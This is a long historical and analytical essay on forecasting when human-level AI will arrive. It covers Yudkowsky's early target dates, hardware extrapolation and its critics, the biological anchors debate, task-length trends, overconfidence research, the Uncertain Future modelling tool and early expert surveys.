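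Yudkowsky had disowned this work long before Garfinkel's essay and had told people to treat its author as somebody else. Nine days after the essay appeared, a commenter linked to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in the discussion, but Garfinkel had already considered the disavowal in the essay and did not think it answered his point. From memory and a quick second look, he thought Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI, but did not explain why he had been so confident about the dates.

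Garfinkel was right about the 2008 post. In it, Yudkowsky wrote at length about how he had argued himself into a dangerous plan, but he never asked why he had thought the plan would work by 2010. A reader, Cormac, came close to raising that question at the time, wondering how much such "gross past failures" had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking.

Other replies were about whether the criticism was fair. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish high school essay. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky had been only about twenty, but answered that few people that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also admitted that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

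Another early commenter argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. The commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky may state what his own model of the problem implies, while most people first adjust their numbers for the chance that they are wrong and for what others think. If he was already skipping these adjustments in 2001, his forecasts left out some of his uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because he did widen his "real guess" of 2008 to 2015 before giving it to others, though only by eight years.

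Garfinkel's criticism counts against the idea that missed dates made Yudkowsky cautious. If Yudkowsky never treated them as forecasting failures, he is unlikely to have changed his forecasts because of them. He may have learned from them privately, but he did not mention it in his account of his own mistakes.

### How much a missed date could teach

A forecaster who started with Yudkowsky's 2001 curve and updated it each year that AI didn't arrive would still not have reached a range a century wide. On the likelier reading of that curve, Yudkowsky gave AI less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2005 and less than a 5% chance of arriving after 2020. Suppose each of those chances was exactly 5%, and that he gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2010, the last year of the curve's peak.

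By late 2002, the years that had passed would have given him almost no reason to change his estimate. Even ruling out every year before 2005 would only have raised the chance of arrival after 2020 from 5% to 5.3%. If 2010 then ended without a Singularity, half of the original probability would be gone. The chance of arrival after 2020 would have doubled to 10%, and he would still have been 90% sure that it would come by 2020.

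The years that passed without a Singularity were weak evidence against his curve because he had given that outcome even odds. They could at most double the weight of any rival view, such as the view that AI would take another hundred years. He would have been forced to abandon the curve only if there were no Singularity by the end of 2020, which in 2014 was still six years away. To reach much wider ranges by 2014, he had to lose confidence in the reasoning behind the curve, and the passing years alone gave him little reason to.

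So failed dates explain very little of why Yudkowsky and Bostrom backed away from their early forecasts, but those failures may have done more to discourage anyone in the circle from naming new dates. By the time Yudkowsky began openly refusing to give dates in 2011, the years 2005, 2008 and 2010 had all passed, and Kelly's list had shown how readily other people would reduce a range to a single year and attach the forecaster's name to it. When Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's statement in 2013, he was speaking for an institute that had once hoped to finish its AI in about 2008.

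## Why computing trends no longer fixed a date

Forecasters had little reason to abandon their early date ranges just because years had passed, but a flaw in the reasoning behind a range could discredit it at any time. Vinge and Bostrom had both started from the growth of computing power. By 2013 Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, doubted that anyone could learn much from such a trend about when AI would arrive.

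### What a hardware projection assumes

Forecasters who extrapolate from hardware estimate how many operations a second the brain performs, project when a computer at a chosen price will match that speed, and assume that suitable software will exist by then. In 2001, for example, Ray Kurzweil calculated that matching a brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023.

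Errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on the forecast date. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a tenfold underestimate delays the date by only five years. Two forecasters whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred could still name years only a decade apart.

The assumption about software matters much more. Suppose computers match the brain in 2025, as projected, but nobody works out how to program a mind until 2060. AI then arrives 35 years later than the projection implied, on machines about ten million times as powerful as the brain. Bostrom had noted a small case of this in 2005, when hardware passed Moravec's estimate without a breakthrough in general AI.

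Computing trends don't establish 2025 as the earliest possible date either. If programmers find a design that needs only a hundredth of the brain's computing power, hardware from about 2015 would be enough to run it.

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that AI's arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Available power rises over time and the power required falls as knowledge accumulates, so at some point there is enough. He thought this made it safe to predict that AI would eventually arrive, but not when, because people had graphed only available power.

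He was sure that the requirement could fall well below the brain's computing power. He repeated the argument about slow, parallel neurons that he had used in 2001 to cut his hardware estimate. He also argued that evolution produces poor designs, and by his figures the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. By 2021, though, he thought the brain's computing power was almost irrelevant to the date.

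### Who gave up the assumption, and when

In 1993, Vinge already expected software trouble, but he emphasized it much more in a 2003 reprint of his essay. According to MIRI, he pointed out there that people might have enough hardware for AI and still not solve the software problem. The expanded text, which an anthology reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (2013), calls this the strongest argument against the possibility of a Singularity. In that scenario, engineers would attempt larger and larger programs but fail to make the parts work together.

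He offered a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in programs, and a thousandfold improvement in hardware, which had once looked decisive, would add no more than the previous one did.

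Yet in the same text Vinge wrote that in 2003 he still found his range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. He treated the software problem as a reason the Singularity might never happen, and did not move either end of the range to allow for a long delay. Someone who thinks the Singularity will come either soon or never can therefore fully accept the missing-software argument and still keep a narrow range.

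Vinge developed the "never" case in two later talks. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* listed the symptoms to expect if the Singularity never came, including failing software projects and demand for hardware that no longer kept up with Moore's law. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) explained how these symptoms were linked. If nobody can write programs that exploit better chips, customers stop paying for them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical limit stands in the way. On this account, forecasters can't project hardware progress separately from software, because it continues only while software gives people a reason to buy better hardware. Vinge imagined old people in a retirement home in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe.

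Yudkowsky objected to the curves for a different reason. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school. The core claim of the accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves that can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The intelligence explosion school does not rely on such a curve. Its core claim is essentially Good's argument, and its strong claim is that each improvement would set off more than one other of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence results.

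Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace human engineers set, even though much faster minds would be designing them. He recalled raising this objection with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs was exactly what would keep Moore's law on track.

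That conflict concerns what happens after AI arrives, so it doesn't refute arrival dates predicted from hardware trends. But separating the schools let Yudkowsky defend the intelligence explosion without defending Kurzweil's charts, so rejecting the charts gave readers no reason to reject the explosion.

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon explicitly separated the case for an intelligence explosion from computing trends. Near the beginning, they said they would not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware progress determines software progress, that faster computers think faster, that technology improves exponentially, or that progress in AI would speed up. They argued instead that an intelligence explosion could come about by several routes, so it might be likely even if nobody could say which would succeed or how long it would take.

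Muehlhauser and Salamon still saw one use for hardware extrapolation. They thought the arrival of whole brain emulation, also called uploading, might be more predictable because evolution has in effect already produced the software. But in 2013 Muehlhauser noted that nobody had yet emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, and that the neuroscience still needed was probably less predictable than the hardware.

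### Could anyone extrapolate software instead?

Software seemed to be the missing part, so in 2013 Muehlhauser looked for a trend in software progress, but he found it too uneven to project. He argued that AI probably needed fundamental mathematical insights, whose timing is very hard to predict. He compared them to the 23 unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900. Mathematicians solved some quickly and others after decades, and many were still open.

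Mathematicians could not even predict the order in which problems would be solved. In the early 1920s, according to a story Muehlhauser took from the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but none would see a proof that the square root of two, raised to the power of itself, is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the reverse order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the transcendence result a few years later and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

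This is a single anecdote, and it is memorable because Hilbert was so wrong. It is relevant to AI only if progress depends mostly on a few insights of that kind, rather than on many small improvements or on running known methods on more hardware.

Measured progress in software was sometimes very fast. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. In 2003 Deep Junior did the same with 15 billion. Chess programs had become a hundred times as efficient in six years, while hardware that doubled in power every eighteen months would have become only sixteen times as powerful.

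Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, improved even more. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Hardware that doubles in speed every eighteen months would take 23 years to match the improvement those algorithms made in fifteen.

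Muehlhauser added that it was easy to find areas where software had progressed very slowly, and he counted natural language processing among those where each advance now took far more effort. Software gains as large as Grötschel's could make an AI date based on hardware trends alone decades too late. But programmers made both gains on problems they already knew how to solve. Nobody could measure how quickly the computing needed for general intelligence was falling, because no program yet had general intelligence.

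### The chess forecast that worked

There was one good example on the other side, and Muehlhauser gave it due weight. In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. The answers were:

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
| 1998 to 2056 | 28 |
| Never | 1 |

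Eleven of the 28 people, all of whom built or worked with chess programs, named 2010 or later. About two thirds of the 28 were too pessimistic, although chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Kurzweil projected that improvement forward in 1990 and was almost exactly right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had similarly found, in a large collection of political predictions, that pundits had trouble beating simple trend extrapolation.

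Some trends could still support forecasts even though hardware extrapolation had failed. In computer chess, forecasters could track playing strength, which was what they wanted to predict. Programs and people play the same game and are rated on the same scale, so a program that keeps improving will eventually pass the champion's rating and can then be expected to beat the champion. This forecast needs no further assumption about software, because the rating already reflects the software's quality.

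Muehlhauser concluded from this that a useful measure has to meet two conditions. It has to improve regularly enough to extrapolate, and some level of it has to reliably indicate that human-level AI has arrived. Computing power per dollar met only the first. So did chess skill, since Deep Blue had shown that a machine could reach the top of the scale without being able to do much else.

One could instead count how many human abilities machines had matched, as I. J. Good and others had suggested. But this requires deciding what counts as one ability, and whether holding a conversation should count as much as playing draughts. Reasonable people could decide differently and get different trends from the same machines. Muehlhauser knew of no measure that met both conditions, and until someone found one, he saw little prospect of predicting when AI would arrive by extrapolation.

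This argument weakens some early forecasts more than others. It removes the main support for Vinge's range, but Bostrom had dated the software separately. Yudkowsky had based his target on nanotechnology and his 2001 forecast mostly on his own design. He recalled in 2021 that as a teenager he had wanted to beat the hardware date, and had spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. Losing confidence in Moore's law as a way to date AI would not by itself have made him less sure of 2008.

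### The dispute of 2021

Hardware extrapolation came back in a more careful form in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology used to estimate how much computing AI will need. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network to match a brain, based on how large the network would have to be and how many examples it would need to learn from. She then projected when some project could afford that much, assuming that better algorithms would halve the cost every two to three years. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her estimated chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

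Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in a long dialogue with largely invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He presented it as the latest in a series of forecasts that each corrected the previous one's choice of what computation to count but kept the same method. Moravec compared computers with a single brain and expected strong AI around 2010. Someone on the internet in about 2006 thought this too easy and counted all the computation that evolution used to produce brains, roughly 10⁴³ operations. Cotra then replaced evolution with the training of neural networks.

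He thought the method was wrong because a machine would use computation differently from a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that comparing computing power only seems more reasonable because people know less about how brains and future AIs use it. Wide error bars didn't help if the central estimate had no bearing on the question.

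He also tested Cotra's allowance for better algorithms against the past. If better algorithms had halved the computing power needed every two or three years, AI would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, and researchers could have reproduced anything AI did in 2021 using 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power. He thought this plainly false, since more computing power would have done little for the neural networks of 2006. He also noticed that the 2020 report's median of 2050 was thirty years away, which matched Charles Platt's old joke that forecasters always place AI thirty years in the future.

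Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimate. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had already accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method and defended it anyway. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, quoted Cotra's reasoning that by the time a project can afford one expensive route to AI, somebody has plausibly succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. The date when the expensive route becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on how long AI will take, and new methods would only make AI arrive sooner.

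Karnofsky was unmoved by Platt's joke. His own median estimate for AI's arrival was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected AI within fifteen years. He even defended Moravec, arguing that if AI arrived at any time in the next few decades, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would have been much nearer the truth than the common view that AI was too remote to think about.

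The upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a language model of the existing design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving well short of human intelligence. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, given decades of further work. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's imagined opponents point out that he can't easily deny that their date is an upper limit while also insisting that it is too late. He granted that there was "some justice to that". He held that the biological estimate was close to worthless as evidence and, separately, that his own picture of the field made him expect AI sooner.

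Karnofsky had the stronger argument on the narrower point that a calculation can be useless for picking a year and still give someone who expects AI after 2100 a reason to reconsider. He could make that case in 2021 partly because AI had changed. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 models because its builders had no standard way to turn more computing power into better results. By 2020 the standard way was to train a larger neural network. One commenter on the dialogue argued that forecasters were right to give computing power the most weight, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. When Vinge and Muehlhauser wrote about missing software, they had much less reason to think that hardware could make up for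 it.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

In 2025 and 2026 many forecasters extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly an hour in early 2025. If the trend held and carried over to real work, they expected that within five years AI would handle many software tasks that take a person a month.

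The objection about missing software does not apply to this trend. Its scores, like chess ratings, measure finished programs, so they already reflect the hardware, algorithms and training used.

Muehlhauser's two conditions still apply. The trend in time horizons has been regular enough to project, but its slope depends on which years are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put it at four to four and a half months. Going from one hour to a working month requires a little over seven doublings, which would take more than four years at seven months each and about two and a half years at four months each. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above sixteen hours, so a projection to a month extends far beyond the measured range.

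It is less clear which length of task would amount to human-level AI. An error there changes the date only a little, as an error about the brain did. If the right threshold is ten times as long as expected, the date moves by about two years, assuming task length doubles every seven months. The more serious worry is that no length is enough. Kwa and his colleagues needed tasks with a clear start and a result they could score, and much paid work has neither. A program could complete month-long software projects and still fail the employment test that Muehlhauser favoured, because it could not do other kinds of jobs.

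## Replacing one story with a probability distribution

Forecasters had no trend they could use to predict when AI would arrive, so they had to rely on their own judgement. By 2006, Yudkowsky had come to distrust his. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) recalled once believing he could give AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. He now called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

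This was a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had sent an earlier version to SL4, the Extropians' list and several others in a June email, *Two draft papers*. The published chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), still includes the passage about his old forecast.

The range he quoted differs from the one he gave in 2001, which ended in 2020 and peaked in 2008 to 2010, so either he made another forecast or he misremembered. Most of the range was still in the future in 2006, so he can't have rejected it because its dates had passed. In his autobiographical posts of 2008 he wrote about how dangerous his early plans had been, but here he criticised how he had made a forecast. He wrote that his mistake was to invent overly detailed scenarios "without realizing that every additional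 detail was an extra burden".

That phrase comes from psychological research on how people judge probabilities, which Yudkowsky found by accident. He read a casual description online of an experiment on overconfidence and found it so hard to believe that he wrote to the person who posted it to ask whether the result was real. He gives no date for this, so it may have happened before or after he dropped his target dates in late 2002.

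### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. A suspension must be at least as likely as a suspension and an invasion together, because it includes every case in which an invasion also happens. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both events together.

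Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story easier to believe even though it required another event to happen. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them could compare the story with the simpler event. Someone who tells a single story about the future also lacks that comparison.

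A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Yudkowsky explain the fallacy at that year's Singularity Summit, thought his example was ridiculous because "plausible" does not mean "probable". But the forecasters in Istanbul had given numerical probabilities. In another experiment that Yudkowsky described, students made the same error with money at stake. They could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, even though the longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does.

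Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way to judge probabilities. People can easily picture a plan succeeding one likely step at a time. They tend to underrate the probability of failure because it can happen in many ways that are each unlikely, which makes it harder to picture.

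Suppose a forecaster's story about AI has five parts: Moore's law continues, the brain turns out to need about as much computing power as expected, a funder appears, a particular design works, and no disaster interrupts the research. If each part independently has a 70% chance of going as expected (an invented number), the whole story has about a 17% chance (0.7^5), so it will probably be wrong even if the forecaster is right that each part is likely. The remaining 83% covers every future in which at least one part goes differently, including some in which AI arrives sooner.

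Yudkowsky noted that people also underestimate how likely it is that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. The research is therefore not an argument for later dates. If there are many ways to build AI, a forecaster can become more confident that one of them will eventually work while becoming less confident about the year.

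### How far the ends should move

Other experiments suggested that people make their ranges far too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 43% did. When another group was asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, 38% of the answers fell outside them. A new group's ranges missed 34% of the answers at first, and 19% after the researchers explained the problem and let the group try again.

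Plans showed the same pattern. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, and only 45% by their 99% date.

These results are evidence against Yudkowsky's method of widening his "real guess" by feel, which gave him a range of 2005 to 2020. The subjects who gave "astonishing" values had also relied on their sense of what would surprise them, and it had misled them badly. His range was also partly a plan for his own institute, so it was open to both kinds of error.

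Psychology experiments on trivia questions and student projects gave him a reason to distrust the width of that range, because they show that people are overconfident in general. But nobody can calculate from those experiments how many decades to add to a forecast of AI.

Yudkowsky also warned that people are tempted to use the research only against their opponents, and that psychology cannot settle a technical question such as how fast an AI would improve. Members of SL4 were already arguing about the draft in May 2006, when one replied to its section on the conjunction fallacy under the title *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*.

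### The Uncertain Future

Staff and visiting fellows at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, tried to build a tool, the *Uncertain Future*, that would protect forecasters from these errors. Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov and Rolf Nelson, with two other developers, did most of the work in the summer of 2008, according to the project notes. They presented the tool at a conference in July 2009 and announced its release that December. It ran in a web browser and let people enter their beliefs about AI and see what dates those implied.

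*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) argued that the best-known futurists each focused on one scenario, when there were far too many plausible scenarios to consider one at a time. It used Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book as its example because he had predicted ranges of years for AI and other developments without giving probabilities. Vinge had given no probabilities for his range either.

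Users answered separate questions, most of them by adjusting a curve on the screen:

| Question | What the user entered |
|---|---|
| Is human-level AI possible in principle? | A single probability |
| When will Moore's law end? | A bell curve over years |
| How much computing power would a brain-like AI need? | A lognormal curve |
| How much money will the best-funded project have? | A lognormal curve |
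| When will scientists know enough about the brain to copy it? | A lognormal curve over years |
| When will somebody build AI without copying the brain? | A lognormal curve over years |
| Will a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupt research? | Chances that could rise or fall up to 2070 |
| Will methods of raising human intelligence speed up research? | When they might arrive and how much they would help |

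A lognormal curve has one hump and a long right tail. It describes the product of many independent factors, much as a bell curve describes their sum. It also suits questions on which people may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, such as how much computing power a brain needs.

Experts' views appeared beside the questions, so someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's estimate. One button loaded a curve showing how the developers interpreted Bostrom's 2008 statement that superintelligence was less than 50% likely by 2033. The curve's median was about 2050, though Bostrom had given no median.

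The developers used a continuous-time Bayes net to combine the answers. A Bayes net is a diagram of which factors affect which others, and the probability of each outcome given its causes. In the continuous-time version, factors can change at any moment, so the probabilities of war, sufficient hardware or a working AI can grow over time. Users supplied the numbers for a diagram whose structure the developers had fixed.

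*A5 Math*, part of the tool's documentation, explains the calculation for brain-like AI. For each year, the program multiplied the probabilities that AI is possible, that a project could afford enough hardware, and that scientists understood the brain well enough. With invented probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% for 2040, the chance of brain-like AI by then would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

The program also counted AI built in some other way. *A6 Math* explains that the program added the probabilities of the two kinds of AI and subtracted the chance that both existed, to avoid counting those futures twice. If the other kind has a 30% chance by 2040, the chance of any AI is 36% + 30% − 11%, or 55%. The program could then adjust this figure for research by people with enhanced intelligence. It used the same rule to add catastrophes, giving, for each year, the probability that AI or a disaster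 had already ended business as usual.

The output was a set of graphs running to 2070. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found that the story they had thought most likely had less than half of the total probability, as in the invented example of five 70% chances. Because users entered a range of values for each factor, the results covered a wide range of futures without anyone having to imagine each one.

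In a LessWrong thread titled *The Uncertain Future*, one user reported the program's results after deliberately entering wide margins of error. The program gave a 70% chance of AI based on brain emulation by 2070, about a 90% chance of AI of any kind, and a 48% chance of a disaster serious enough to curtail research. The chance that either AI or a disaster would have occurred reached 50% by about 2029. The user did not fully endorse these numbers because the questions had felt like gross simplifications.

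This user entered wide margins and still got a 90% chance of AI within about sixty years, if no disaster came first. So not everyone who used the tool said that AI might take centuries.

### How a delay in software produces a century-wide range

A much simpler model shows how a forecaster can reach a range like those MIRI and Bostrom later published. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that computers become powerful enough for AI in 2020 and that programmers then need an unknown number of years to write the software. The forecaster's best guess is thirty years, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

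A lognormal delay with a median of 30 years and a sigma of 1 represents this belief. Sigma measures the spread, and a value of 1 gives the true delay about a two in three chance of falling within a factor of 2.7 of the median, or between 11 and 82 years. The chance that AI has arrived then reaches 10% in about 2028, 50% in 2050 and 90% in about 2128.

The range is a hundred years wide, and it is lopsided because a delay can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. Multiplying 30 years by 3.6 adds 78 years, while dividing by 3.6 removes only 22. The forecaster can expect AI around the middle of the century and still leave a 10% chance that it arrives after 2128.

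Almost all of the width comes from sigma:

| Sigma | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2036 | 2050 | 2077 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2050 | 2128 |
| 1.5 | 2024 | 2050 | 2225 |

Moving the hardware date by five years would move all of these dates by five years without changing the width of the range. Nobody had measured sigma, because nobody had ever written the software for a human-level AI. Forecasters had to choose a value using their own judgment, and raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 widens the range from about 40 years to about 200.

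### Multiplying by hand

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke the question down without a computer. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, wanted to know which probabilities a reasonable person could give, and he divided Vinge's argument into three steps:

| Step | Reasonable | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds human-level AI within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
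| If so, it rapidly and repeatedly improves itself | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| If so, it makes the world unrecognisable | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

He set the bounds using research on overconfidence. Even leading experts did not yet understand how the brain works, so he thought anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% or 99% chance was claiming an insight that nobody had. He also thought there was at least a few per cent chance that civilisation would suffer a major setback within the century, which was another reason to stay below 99%.

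Nielsen's result is a range of opinions rather than a single wide forecast. The people at its two ends would put the chance of the Singularity happening within a hundred years at one in 500 and almost three in four. Neither estimate includes when in that period it was likely to happen. Nielsen used the low figure to argue that even a determined sceptic should take the possibility of the Singularity seriously.

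His multiplication is sounder than the tool's in one respect. Each of his later probabilities assumes that the previous step has happened, so the product is correct even if the steps affect each other. The tool multiplied its probabilities as though they were unrelated.

But the number of steps affects his answer. Because he capped each step at 90%, the highest overall estimate he could consider reasonable was 73%. If he had divided the same argument into ten steps with the same cap, the ceiling would have been 35%. Anyone estimating the later steps has already assumed that the earlier ones succeeded, which may be a good reason to give the later ones more than 90%. Modest-looking caps on individual steps can therefore make the overall estimate overconfident.

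Anders Sandberg of FHI later ran many computer simulations of when brain emulation would arrive, each with randomly chosen values for the uncertain factors.

### What a wide output can establish

None of these methods can show that a range is the right width. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* told users that people are usually overconfident and should "just widen your distributions". Someone who followed this advice would get a wide range of dates, but mainly because they had entered wide ranges. Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 90% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure, so their ranges can be too wide as well as too narrow. AI will arrive at most once, so its arrival alone can't test a forecaster's calibration.

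The developers recognised that treating the factors as independent was a serious simplification. If all technologies depend on the same underlying rate of progress, they could all come sooner than expected or all later. The developers warned that a very early AI and a long stagnation were both more likely than their model showed.

The LessWrong user's results show how much this could matter. If brain-based AI had a 70% chance of arriving by 2070 and AI of any kind had a 90% chance, the program's rule implies that the other kind had about a 67% chance. The program treated the failures of the two routes as unrelated, which put the chance of no AI by 2070 at 10%. If the same obstacle would defeat both routes, that chance could be as high as 30%, even if the user's beliefs about each route stayed the same.

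Users also couldn't add factors the developers had left out. The LessWrong user wanted questions about energy supplies, and thought a small nuclear exchange might speed up research by frightening governments into funding it. In 2013 Muehlhauser listed developments that could change the pace of AI, and the tool covered some of them, including the end of Moore's law, the collapse of society and human enhancement. It had no separate question about people choosing not to build AI, or about a race between governments after an event like the launch of Sputnik. Writing for MIRI, Muehlhauser called the tool a "simple toy model", though he recommended dividing a forecast into parts and hoped somebody would build something closer to a climate model.

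Another limit was that the graphs stopped in 2070. A user who thought AI had a 40% chance of coming later would not learn whether that meant 2080 or 2400. The LessWrong user had also felt drawn by the tool towards treating 2070 as "the end of time".

The method was more useful for finding out why two people disagreed. Rayhawk and colleagues pointed out that they could compare their answers one by one and argue about the one on which they differed. This works even if both final ranges are badly wrong.

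### Narrower ranges from the same method

Forecasters still combine uncertain factors in this way. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes an interactive model and its members' probability distributions for when AI systems will fully automate software engineering. That is a narrower event than human-level AI, so the dates are not directly comparable with those of 2009.

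Forecasting models from 2025 and 2026 can give much narrower ranges because they start from measured trends, especially the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation requires eight to eleven more doublings of task length, and that each doubling takes four to seven months. Full automation would then take between 32 and 77 months, a range of less than four years. In the delayed software example, with a sigma of 1, the 10% and 90% dates were a century apart.

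Forecasters in 2009 had no comparable measurement to use, so they had to guess how long an unknown invention would take. A four-year range is better than a century-long one only if the trend continues and enough doublings would really amount to full automation. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, because there isn't enough evidence.

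A forecaster can accept that argument and still use the trend. Someone who gives the trend a 70% chance of holding, and expects a long delay if it fails, would have a median date within the four-year range. But their 90% date would fall after that range, and would depend on how long they expected AI to take if the trend failed.

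## What surveys and audits of past predictions showed

Between 2006 and 2013, researchers polled several groups of experts about when human-level AI would arrive, and in 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reviewed the dates that people had already published. Such work could help forecasters decide how wide a range to give. It came too late to explain why Yudkowsky gave up his target dates in 2002, but MIRI and Bostrom had access to most of it when they published their ranges in 2013 and 2014.

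### What the experts answered

In 2006, fifty years after hosting the summer workshop that launched AI research, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50. The audience voted electronically on the earliest that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years. The audience included the workshop's surviving members and several dozen students, and few of the researchers present were trying to build human-level AI. The organisers never published the votes, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

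The question's wording probably explains much of this. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Only 15 of 110 voters answered "never", and 51 said within fifty years. Some of those who ruled out simulating every aspect of intelligence apparently thought a machine might still simulate thought.

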